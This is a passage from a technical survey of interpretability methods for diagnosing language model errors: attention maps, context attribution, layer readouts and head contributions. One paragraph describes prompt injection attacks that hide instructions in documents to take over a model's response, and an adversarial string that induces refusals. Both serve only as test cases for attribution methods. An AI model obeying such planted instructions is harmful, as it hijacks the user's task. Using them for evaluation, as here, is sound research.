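The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards differences between their attention maps.

They added two controls. The first was a model with uniform attention, to test whether the task needs attention at all. The second used attention maps as fixed weights in a simple model that processes each word separately. This guided model should do well if the maps reflect which words are informative. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of actual positives found with the share of positive predictions that are right (1 is perfect).

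| Task | Ordinary model | Uniform attention | Retrained rival | Guided by ordinary map | Guided by rival's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia type | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On two news tasks, uniform attention lowered the score by less than 0.01, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those tasks. Scrambling attention reveals little when the model doesn't need attention for the task.

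The retrained adversarial models matched the ordinary models' accuracy, but their attention maps diverged from the originals by at least 0.4 on average. A complete model can therefore learn adversarial attention, though Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the text-by-text search made this look considerably easier than it is. They also trained eight ordinary models from different random starting points. The maps stayed similar on SST but varied widely on summaries in the diabetes dataset that lacked the diagnosis, so a large adversarial difference on those summaries is less impressive.

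The rivals' maps were poor guides on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention captures a real relationship between words and labels. That seems right, but the result doesn't establish that the ordinary map is faithful. A rival's recurrent network may have moved information to the positions that the rival attends to. Its map would then describe the rival accurately but still be useless to a model that processes each word separately. The rivals in this test were also more extreme than those in the table's fourth column, and the diabetes rival's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690.

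Part of the dispute is about whether an "explanation" has to be faithful or only plausible. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that researchers use the word in both senses, and that only human readers can judge plausibility. Finding a second attention map for the same prediction doesn't refute the first as a plausible explanation. But they accept that if explanations have to be faithful, it is a problem when a model can produce very different maps for the same prediction.

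The objection to adversarial attention maps built separately for each text is sound. Such a map shows that the final layer would have produced much the same output with other attention weights, not that the model used other words. A model retrained to produce different maps is a different model, so its maps don't contradict the original's either. They do show that accurate predictions alone are no evidence for one map over another.

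The finding about mixing also still holds. Attention was a fairly good guide in classifiers that kept words separate, but a poor one in classifiers that mixed them first. This matters more for current models because a transformer mixes information between positions at every layer. But none of the three papers tested a large language model, and Serrano and Smith warn that attention with several heads may behave differently.

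### Attended inputs that count against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't show whether a word supports the answer or counts against it. A restaurant review might praise the service and criticize the food. A classifier that labels the review negative may attend strongly to both the praise and the criticism, although the praise makes that label less likely.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They take the input item $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign, remove it and compute the change in confidence

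$$\Delta C = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus x^*),$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's original answer. An explanation fails on that input if its weight and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. For attention, this means that the model became more confident after losing the item it had attended to most.

Attention failed on 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient reduced the failures to 2%, 3% and 6%. Liu and colleagues then separated the gradient's sign from its size:

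| Explanation | Yelp | News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × full gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the sign, but the size helped at least as much. Adding only the sign leaves the same item at the top and corrects the direction of its effect. Adding only the size can put a different item at the top, but the weights stay positive. So attention seems to fail partly because it lacks a sign and partly because its top item often hardly matters. Removing such an item could easily move confidence slightly in either direction, and the test counts any rise, however small, as a failure.

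They also found that failures generally became more frequent as they added layers to the classifiers. Their models included transformers that combine text and images, but these were much smaller than current language models.

### Removing parts of the context

For large models, researchers now often start by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that estimates how much each part of a supplied text contributed to an answer. The method needs only the probability of that answer under altered versions of the text, not attention weights.

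1. Split the text into parts, usually sentences, and let the model answer from the full text.
2. Make a number of altered texts, keeping or removing each sentence with equal chance.
3. For each altered text, compute the probability $p$ that the model would give its original answer, and convert it to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model, $\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score.

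The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. LASSO suits this problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it lets the method work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

In the library case there are only four possible texts, so one can try them all. Suppose the model answers 1954 with these probabilities:

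| Sentences kept | Probability of "1954" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| New library only | 0.97 | 3.48 |
| Old library only | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| Neither | 0.02 | −3.89 |

An ordinary linear fit gives the sentence about the new library a score of 6.6 and the one about the old library 0.2, so the answer depended on the right sentence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored each method by how much the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences. For a second measure, they removed new random sets of sentences, predicted each removal's effect by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, and computed the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that need several documents, and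 news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on both measures.

Attention averaged over all heads and layers, one of the alternatives, came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. An investigator who tested it only on Llama-3-8B would have been far too confident in it.

Planted instructions provide a stricter check because the experimenter knows what caused the answer. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a document to take over the model's response. Among 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, ContextCite gave the hidden instruction the highest score in 90. For 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% of cases. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, which contained a string of characters optimised to cause refusals, but ContextCite gave the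 top score to a sentence about a war protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the string, so the method had probably found the real cause. These attacks are easy cases because a single sentence usually controls the whole response.

This method runs the model once for each altered text. Removing every sentence in turn would take far more runs, about 166 for an average article in the Wikipedia dataset and 872 for the longest. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to remove sentences one at a time, partly by using a smaller model as a stand-in, but the smaller the stand-in, the less faithful its scores are to the original model.

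### Influence and support

Scores of this kind measure how much a sentence influences the answer, not whether it supports the answer. If the model wrongly answers 1931 because it misread the passage, the sentence about the old library should get a high score despite not supporting that answer. If the model recalled a year from training, no sentence should score high. Removal can therefore help separate misreading from recall. It can't show whether the model failed to attend to "1954" or attended to it and extracted the wrong content, because it only tests how changing the text affects the answer.

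To check answers, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it whether its own answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the probability it assigned to "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than when it received the whole text. Some of the gain may come from the shorter input. Comparing against the same number of sentences chosen by another method would have been a more informative control.

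### Learning which heads to trust

Averaging attention assumes that every head is equally informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how far each head's weights predict the effect of removing text. Their method, AT2, gives a source $s$ (a token, sentence or passage) the score

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{l,h}\, \bar A_{l,h}(s).$$

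Here $\bar A_{l,h}(s)$ is the total attention from head $h$ in layer $l$ to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$ is the same for every text. It can be negative, so the method can partly correct for heads whose attention is associated with a lower probability of the answer.

To learn the coefficients, they make 32 random removals for each of 2,000 training examples, blocking attention to the removed tokens at every head and layer instead of deleting the words. The coefficients start out equal, which is the same as average attention. Training then adjusts them to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the log-odds of the original answer.

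Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, the number needed to remove text 32 times for each of 2,000 answers. After that, scoring an answer takes less than half the time of one run, even when the program has to recompute the attention weights because it did not store them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 400 examples from each dataset. They used the same two measures as for ContextCite. AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients, and did about as well as fitting a new linear model to each text using many removals. This was also true on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

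These results show that attention weights contain much information about influence, and that averaging them can hide it. The useful heads differ between models. In Phi-3.5-mini the large coefficients are mostly in the middle layers, while in the other two models they are spread more evenly. A large coefficient doesn't prove that the head carried the information, since its attention may only correlate with what another component does.

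For the reasoning model, AT2's sources also included sentences from the model's own reasoning, so the method can estimate which of them influenced the final answer. If the sentence "the new one opened in 1931" gets a high score and the passage gets a low one, the error probably arose during the reasoning.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image. The method averages each head's attention over a region and a span of the answer, which gives 1,152 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. A learned estimator uses these numbers to predict the effect of blocking attention to that region. Its training features come only from cases in which the model's final answer was correct. This may give cleaner data, but it is a drawback for studying hallucinations, because attention could relate to influence differently when the model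 goes wrong.

### Why removal is an imperfect standard

AT2 learns from removals, and most of the tests above use removals to judge which inputs mattered, so flaws in this method affect the results. A text with half its sentences missing is unlike most text a model processes. For example, removal may leave "It opened in 1954" without the sentence that explains what "it" is. The probability of the answer can then fall because the text no longer makes sense, even if the missing sentence supplied none of the answer's content.

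The method of removing text can also affect the result. ContextCite deletes words, which shortens the text and brings distant sentences closer together, while AT2 blocks attention to them and leaves the other words in place. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over deletion, blocked attention and replacement with a neutral token because no single method is clearly right. An effect that appears under only one method may be an artifact of that method.

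Redundant evidence causes a different error. Suppose two sentences in the passage each give the new library's date, and the model answers 1954 with probability 0.95 when it sees either or both, but 0.02 when it sees neither. Removing one sentence at a time doesn't change the probability, so leave-one-out gives each a score of zero even if the model used both. Random removals do better because they sometimes remove both sentences. An ordinary linear fit to the log-odds for the four possible texts gives each sentence a score of 3.4. But the fit treats the effects as additive, so it predicts a probability of about 0.77 when one sentence remains, instead of 0.95.

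Scores can also average opposite effects. In the four-text example for the library question, the sentence about the old library slightly lowers the chance of 1954 when the other sentence is present and raises it when the other is absent. Its score of 0.2 is an average of these two effects, so it doesn't accurately describe either one.

A model's memory can also act as redundant evidence. If the model learned in training that the library opened in 1954, it may copy the year from the passage when the passage is there and recall it when it isn't. Removing the sentence then has almost no effect on the answer, even though the model used the sentence when it was present. A low score on a real, well-known fact is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the document. Testing with invented facts avoids this problem because the model can't have memorised them.

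## How candidate answers compete and combine across layers

Researchers can follow rival answers by decoding the residual stream after each layer, or by dividing an answer's final score among the components that contributed to it. Both methods are more direct than deleting a sentence from the input, which can show that an answer depended on the sentence but not how the model used it.

### Decoding an intermediate layer

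The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist described the logit lens on the forum LessWrong in 2020. For the vector at the final position after layer $l$, it computes

$$p^{l} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(x_n^{l})\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the model's final normalisation step. After the last layer, $p^l$ is the model's actual output. At an earlier layer it is the output the model would give if all later layers added nothing.

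A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how a candidate trajectory arises. The example ignores normalisation and uses the unembedding vectors (1, 1) for "1954" and (1.5, −0.5) for "1931". If the vector after layer 20 is (2, 1), 1954 scores 3 and 1931 scores 2.5, which gives 1954 62% of the probability that the two dates share. Layer 21 then adds (1, −1), and the vector becomes (3, 0). 1954 still scores 3, but 1931 now scores 4.5 and has 82% of the shared probability. So 1954 lost its lead because layer 21 raised the score of 1931 by 2, not because its own score fell.

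The logit lens assumes that every layer represents an answer in the same way as the last one. Training doesn't guarantee this, since a layer's output only has to be useful to the layers after it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, warn that the method can misjudge the importance of words, especially in early layers. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore learns a translation for each layer:

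$$p^{l} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_l\,x_n^{l} + b_l)\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_l$ and the offset $b_l$ so that the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model itself stays fixed. The drawback for diagnosis is that the translation may use any cue that predicts the final output, including one the model has not yet turned into an answer at that layer.

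The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026) uses the model's later computation instead of a learned translation. It is named after the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in one vector would change a later one. In principle, multiplying a layer's vector by such a matrix approximates how the later layers would transform it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the lens as decoding "computational dispositions" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals that also covers the other two lenses.

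### How components add up to an answer

A layer readout shows when an answer became more or less likely relative to its competitors, and head contributions help show why. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so a component's contribution to one answer is informative only when compared with its contribution to others. For example, a head that adds 2 points to both 1954 and 1931 doesn't affect the choice between them.

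Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, divided each head's contribution further, according to the token that the head read. Because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, token $i$ contributes

$$A(n,i)\;V(i)\cdot w_t$$

to the score of answer $t$ through that head. Unlike an attention weight, this number can be negative.

Chughtai and colleagues used the method to study how Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls facts. A typical prompt was "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The prompt gives a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (being in a country), and the model has to supply the attribute that fits both, Italy. They tracked the right answer and two groups of wrong ones: attributes that fit only the subject, such as Rome, and attributes that fit only the relation, such as Spain.

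They called a head a subject head if its average contribution to the right answer from the subject's tokens was more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens. Subject heads extract facts about the subject whatever the question is. One of them raises "basketball" substantially even when the question is which country Michael Jordan is from. For relation heads, the ratio is reversed. They raise many answers of the requested kind, such as a range of countries, without favouring the right one. The feed-forward blocks at the last token do the same. Mixed heads draw on both the subject's and the relation's tokens.

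No single group reliably identifies the answer, but the right answer gets support from all of them. An invented example for the prompt "The capital of Australia is" shows the arithmetic:

| Component | Canberra | Sydney | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Total with relation heads at a quarter of their strength | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.6 |

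The subject heads raise the score of Sydney most, because texts about Australia mention it often. The relation heads raise capitals in general, so they add as much to Paris as to Canberra. When the two contributions are combined, Canberra ranks first. With the relation heads at a quarter of their strength, Sydney scores 2.3 and Canberra 2.1, although the information about Canberra at the subject's tokens hasn't changed. The model would then answer Sydney even though its internal records still contained strong support for Canberra.

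Candidate trajectories can also be hard to interpret. In the example, if the subject heads sit in earlier layers than the relation heads, a readout taken between them shows Sydney ahead by 2.0 to 1.5, even in the run that ends with the right answer. A wrong answer's lead in the middle layers may therefore be a normal part of correct recall. Someone who looks only at hallucinating runs could mistake that lead for the cause of the error.

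Chughtai and colleagues suggest that models combine evidence in this way because several simple mechanisms are easier to build than one exact lookup. Slightly raising the scores of some wrong answers does little harm, because softmax turns a clear lead in score into a large difference in probability. They also patched the strongest relation heads to test whether these heads depend on the subject, and found no drop in average performance. This is causal evidence for one part of the account. However, preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

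The evidence comes from a small, handwritten set of prompts, restricted to cases where the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, so it mainly concerns successful recall. Hallucinations could plausibly arise when the balance between these components shifts, as in the Australian example, but the study did not test this. Assigning contributions to source tokens also works best on short prompts, because in a long document earlier layers may have moved information about the subject to other positions.

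### Memory against the supplied text

Competition between answers is easier to observe when the experimenter creates it. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. They paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to produce 62,992 prompts. Pythia-1.4b answered with the capital it had learned in training 43% of the time and with the one in the prompt 26% of the time.

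The model was more likely to give the remembered capital for countries mentioned often in the training data, and less likely to adopt the city in the prompt if that city appeared often in the data. Among the models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, larger ones relied more on memory.

Yu and colleagues then measured every head's contribution to the two cities' scores on 200 prompts and identified a memory head, which raises the score of the remembered capital, and an in-context head, which raises the score of the city in the prompt. They multiplied the memory head's value vectors by −0.7, so that the head lowered the scores it would normally raise. On the full set, the share of answers that used the city in the prompt rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that used the remembered capital fell to 4%. Turning the same head up raised the share of remembered answers only from 43%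 to 50%.

So changing a single head can change which answer the model gives, but this doesn't mean that the head normally decides the answer. Reversing a head's output is a stronger change than switching it off, and it may push the model into states that ordinary text rarely produces. The head is also more specialized than its name suggests, since its weights mostly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues tested the same change on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, remembered answers and answers from the prompt both became less common.

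Ortu and colleagues studied the same conflict in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They kept only facts that the model knew and could express in one token. GPT-2 small copied the false word in 96% of cases.

The logit lens showed the scores of "Google" and "Apple" at the last position rising from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 by the final layers. The copied word, "Google", gradually pulled ahead after the fifth layer. Because both scores rise, an increase in the score for "Google" is uninformative unless it is compared with the score for "Apple". Attention blocks contributed more to the difference between the two scores than feed-forward blocks did, and the early layers contributed almost nothing.

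In GPT-2, two heads account for about 70% of all the support for the true answer, measured as the negative part of the difference between the copied word's score and the true word's. Both heads attend mainly to "Google" and lower its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by 5, the share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%.

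When these heads attend more to the wrong word, the right answer becomes more likely. An investigator with only an attention log would probably conclude the opposite, because the heads that copy "Google" attend to the same token. To tell copying from suppression, the investigator needs the sign of each head's contribution to the "Google" logit.

The suppressing heads seem to suppress copying in general, so they reduce true answers as well as false ones. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, reproduced most of these results and then changed the first statement in each prompt to a true one. True answers became steadily less common as the researchers strengthened the heads' attention. With the attention weights multiplied by 10, both models gave the right word less than 70% of the time, although it appeared in the sentence just before. Pythia's other answers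 were mostly "the" or "also".

Campregher and colleagues found another reason why strengthening the heads had appeared to improve recall. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the right answer. With the weights multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the rest. In 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true word nor the false one. Much of the apparent recall in GPT-2 may therefore have been copying from the subject. The effect was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where strengthening the heads still raised true answers from about 30% to 40% on prompts whose subject didn't contain the answer.

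A head's role also varies with the kind of fact. One head in Pythia-6.9B supports the copied word when the answer is a location and the remembered word when it is a language. Its average contribution across the dataset is close to zero, so a search for influential heads would normally miss it. The prompt's wording also affects which answer the model gives. With no change to its heads, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 412 of 10,000 prompts when the two sentences had the same form, and in 2,186 when the first sentence had the form "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google."

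Investigators can't rely on a fixed list of memory heads and context heads to tell whether an answer came from memory or from a document. They would need to check the list for each model, and probably for each subject area and style of prompt. Even a correct list would not be enough to identify a hallucination, since either the document or the model's memory may be wrong.

### Trajectories of wrong answers

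Researchers planted the conflicts in the experiments on capitals and companies. Other studies look for patterns in the trajectories of false answers that models give without being shown misleading text.

Sun (2025), in *CHAIR*, scored the reference answers in the TruthfulQA benchmark at every layer of two models. The score of an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ at layer $l$ is

$$s_l(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \log p^{l}(a_j \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

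Sun applies the unembedding matrix without the final normalisation, so these readouts differ slightly from the standard logit lens. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the scores barely change in the lower half of the network. There they mostly reflect the answer's length, because each extra token adds a similar negative amount. The candidates separate in the upper half. For one question, the scores of the true answers rose by 6 to 8 per layer near the end of the network, and those of the false answers by 2 to 4. Per token, the true answers' scores rose about 1.5 times as fast.

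CHAIR reduces each trace to six numbers: its final value, mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and slope. A logistic regression with seven parameters, trained on labelled answers, uses these numbers to rank the candidates. CHAIR raised MC1, the share of questions for which a true answer ranks above every false one, from 0.41 to 0.51 for Llama-3 and from 0.48 to 0.53 for Mistral-7B. DoLa, an earlier method that contrasts the last layer with one other, scored 0.38 on both. About 15 labelled questions were enough for fairly stable gains, with a median of about 0.06.

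A classifier trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, also helped on TruthfulQA, which suggests that the traces contain more than quirks of one dataset. The results on MMLU itself are less clear. Llama-3 gains 0.03 in the main comparison without a worked example in the prompt, but 0.11 in the comparison across benchmarks. With one worked example, the gain disappears.

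The features in CHAIR may also encode answer length rather than truth. The final-layer score sums log-probabilities, so it penalises long answers. In Sun's clearest example, the false answer that stayed ahead had only four tokens, whereas the true ones had 9 to 13. A classifier given the flat lower part of each trace could learn to correct for length. Comparing CHAIR with a length-adjusted final-layer score would show how much of its gain comes from the way scores change across layers.

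*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) combines several interpretability methods to trace how associations in the prompt lead to the output, and it looks for a commitment layer, after which a hallucination is inevitable. It attributes such failures to a conflict in which quick associations outweigh the processing of context. This resembles the Australian example, where Sydney's association with the country outweighs the word "capital". But a trajectory shows only that the right answer did not recover in the recorded run. An intervention after the supposed commitment layer would be needed to show whether recovery was still possible.

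*TRACE* (Ranade, 2026), a preprint, uses trajectories across layers to correct answers without labelled examples. For each candidate answer, the method computes the average log-probability per token at every layer. Averaging removes the most direct effect of answer length. Ranade describes three patterns and gives a case for each.

The first case is a question about whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both tequila cocktails. "Yes" is the most probable answer through almost the entire network, until the last layers shift the probability to "not both drinks". Ranade treats "yes" as the truthful answer that the model suppressed, but a gin and tonic is made with gin, so "yes" is false. Either the label or Ranade's account of the question must be wrong, and if the question is as described, the last layers corrected an error.

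In the second case, the question is about a birthplace, and the correct answer is Vestfold, a Norwegian county. "Vestfold" is strongest in the earliest layers, but its lead shrinks steadily in later layers, and the model finally answers "born in Oslo". In the third case, the question is what tastes so good that cats ask for it by name. The true answer, that cats can't ask, takes the lead at a middle layer, but several false answers remain competitive throughout, and "catnip" leads at the final layer.

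To choose a correction, TRACE first measures whether the candidates compete along one direction or several. It takes the layers from the middle of the network to just before the last, subtracts each layer's average score, and collects the results in a matrix $X$ with one row per candidate. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, the effective dimension is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \cdots}.$$

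It equals 1 if the layers differ only in how strongly they express a single pattern of preferences or its reverse. With two candidates it is always 1, because only the difference between them can vary. Eigenvalues of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.22.

The distinction matters because mixing scores cannot produce some corrections. If the last layer scores three candidates 3, 2 and 1, and a summary of other layers scores them 2, 3 and 1, no weighting of the two puts the third candidate first. When $d_{\text{eff}}$ exceeds 1.0015, TRACE therefore looks for the single layer with the clearest leader and adopts its ranking, if the last layer is uncertain and a middle layer has a much larger gap between its top two candidates. The threshold is so low that a second eigenvalue less than a thousandth the size of the first is enough to exceed it.

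When candidate answers compete along one direction, TRACE uses a ratio computed from the model's weights to choose between two corrections. In nine of the 15 models, it either replaces the final scores with a summary of several layers or moves them in the opposite direction. In the other six, it uses the scores at layer 0 whenever the last layer's confidence is low.

Ranade tested the method on TruthfulQA and on the question and summary parts of HaluEval. MC1 improved in all 45 combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 12.26 percentage points. The average gain was about 6.7 points on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on the HaluEval questions and 17.0 on the summaries.

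Much of this gain seems to have little to do with recovering suppressed knowledge. Each HaluEval item has two candidates, so random choice would score 50%, but 13 of the 15 models started below that on the summaries. Gemma-3-1B had the largest improvement in the study, gaining 47.2 points from a baseline of 30.2%, but reversing all its original choices would have brought it to about 70%. A baseline this far below chance suggests that the ordinary score is systematically biased, perhaps towards the style of the false summaries, and a method can improve accuracy by undoing such a bias without detecting falsehood.

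The correction that uses layer 0 is even harder to explain as recovered knowledge. Layer 0 is the embedding, before any attention head has moved information between positions. A readout there depends only on the token at that position, so a candidate's score can't reflect the question. It reflects which of the candidate's tokens tend to follow one another and, at most, the last token of the prompt. Yet for the six models that use this correction, it produced the whole gain on both parts of HaluEval, 9.1 points on average. Those points must come from surface features of the candidates. Ranade excludes layer 0 elsewhere in the method because its readout reflects the input token, but doesn't apply that reasoning here.

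The part of TRACE that selects a decisive middle layer comes closest to what a diagnostician needs. With the other two corrections removed, it improved MC1 by 2.10 points on average. It can't act on HaluEval's two-candidate items, so the gain comes entirely from TruthfulQA, where it averages about 6 points per model. On one TruthfulQA item in Qwen3-14B, the true answer led through layer 39, but the final layer ranked "21 years old" first. TRACE adopted the ranking at layer 31 and restored the true answer. Cases like this are the better evidence that a trajectory can contain a useful alternative to the final output.

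Both CHAIR and TRACE also receive the candidate answers in advance, including a true one. A user who reads "Sydney" in an ordinary response has no such list. Sampling several answers from the model could produce one, but it might not include the right answer. The results therefore show that trajectories can help choose between supplied answers, but not that they can flag a single false answer when there are no alternatives to compare it with.

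### Where layer readouts mislead

A readout always produces probabilities, even at a layer that contains nothing resembling an answer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the top predictions in early layers are mostly frequent words, which later layers replace as the context takes effect. A candidate made of common words may therefore lead in early layers for almost any question. This weakens the case that later layers suppressed an answer the model already had. A simple control is to score the same candidates after an unrelated question. If the early lead remains, it comes from the candidate's wording rather than knowledge about the subject.

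Readouts can also miss information that the model uses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes a task on which researchers could steer a model to the right output with an accuracy of 0.88 by adding a vector to its residual stream, while the logit lens and the tuned lens both had an accuracy of only 0.056. Intermediate layers may represent a task, a comparison or a position in the text instead of the answer, and a lens that can only express vocabulary items cannot show these well.

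For the library question, if the score for 1954 is high at layer 20 and then falls, the later layers are worth testing. The high score does not prove that the model had settled on 1954, because it may come from heads that retrieve any date in the passage. Even if 1954 never appears in the readouts, the model may have located the right sentence and be carrying a pointer to it that later heads would use to fetch the date.

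Multi-token answers are harder to trace because a readout at the last token of the question covers only the first token of the answer. Two candidate names that begin with the same token have identical trajectories there, even if the model strongly favours one. Ortu and colleagues avoided this by using only single-token answers. CHAIR and TRACE avoid it by running the model on each complete candidate, but then the model processes every token after the first with the candidate's earlier tokens already in context. Their traces therefore describe how the model processes a finished answer, which may differ from how it would have arrived at it.

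## Misread inputs when the location of the evidence is known

To tell whether a model misread its input, an investigator has to know which part of the input contained the answer. Ordinary documents rarely have this part marked, so researchers place the evidence themselves or ask people to mark it. They can then compare the model's attention with that location, separately for correct and wrong answers.

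*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes a common design, the needle-in-a-haystack test. The experimenter inserts a short answer, the needle, at a random point among irrelevant passages and asks the model for it. Researchers find retrieval heads by scoring each head on the overlap between the tokens it retrieves and those of the needle. This identifies heads that retrieve the needle when the model succeeds, so explaining an error requires examining such heads on the trials where the model fails.

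### Missed matches in a letter task

Gong did this with the N-back task, a standard test of human working memory. The model reads a series of letters and judges whether each one matches the letter N positions earlier, called the target. With N = 2, the last letter of "t, r, k, r" is a match. The last letter of "r, t, k, r" isn't, but the first "r" is a lure because it repeats the current letter at the wrong distance. Each series has 24 letters and four lures. The prompt gives the right answer after every earlier letter, so the model's earlier mistakes don't affect its later answers.

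The study covers 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. It measures performance by

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where the hit rate is the share of matches that the model detects, the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches it reports as matches, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Guessing gives 0. A model with a hit rate of 0.81 and a false-alarm rate of 0.23 has a $d'$ of about 1.6. The median fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. Most of the errors involved lures: at N = 2, models reported a match for a median of 79% of lures one position away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-matches.

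These errors may occur because the heads attend to a neighbouring letter instead of the target, or because they attend to the target but content from other letters corrupts the comparison. To distinguish these explanations, Gong used patching to find the heads responsible for the task. At N = 2, the most important head alone accounted for 16% to 73% of the difference between a run with a match and one without, depending on the model. Gong then added up the attention that the top five heads sent from the current letter to the target's line and to the lines just before and after it. The heads count as locating the target if its line gets at least as much attention as either neighbouring line.

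On misses, where the model answers "no match" to a real match, the heads located the target in a median of 84% to 93% of trials for N = 2 to 4. The median was 88% to 91% for matches that models detected. For a typical model in the study, then, this measure of attention looks much the same whether the model detects a match or misses it.

To find where the answer went wrong, Gong trained a classifier on correct trials to read the answer from the outputs of the five heads, and applied it to the misses. On a median of 41% to 57% of misses, depending on N, attention was on the target but the heads' outputs already pointed to "no match". On 27% to 43%, the outputs pointed to the right answer, which the model then lost. The medians conceal large differences between models:

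| Models | N | Attention elsewhere | On target, heads' output wrong | On target, right answer lost later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 14 models | 2 | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| Median of 14 models | 3 | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 45% | 36% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 68% | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 51% | 36% | 13% |

(The medians leave out GPT-2 Large, whose top heads attend to none of the three lines.)

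Qwen2.5-14B is the largest model in the study and the most accurate at N = 2, yet its top heads attended elsewhere on most misses. So the claim that models usually find the target but misread it doesn't hold for this model, at least on the study's measure. One possible reason is that larger models spread the task over more heads. Replacing the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages lowered $d'$ by about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models, but by only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-14B at N = 2 and 0.17 at N = 3. If the top five heads contribute so little, their attention can't show whether the model as a whole located the target. This problem may well be worse in current models, many of which are far larger.

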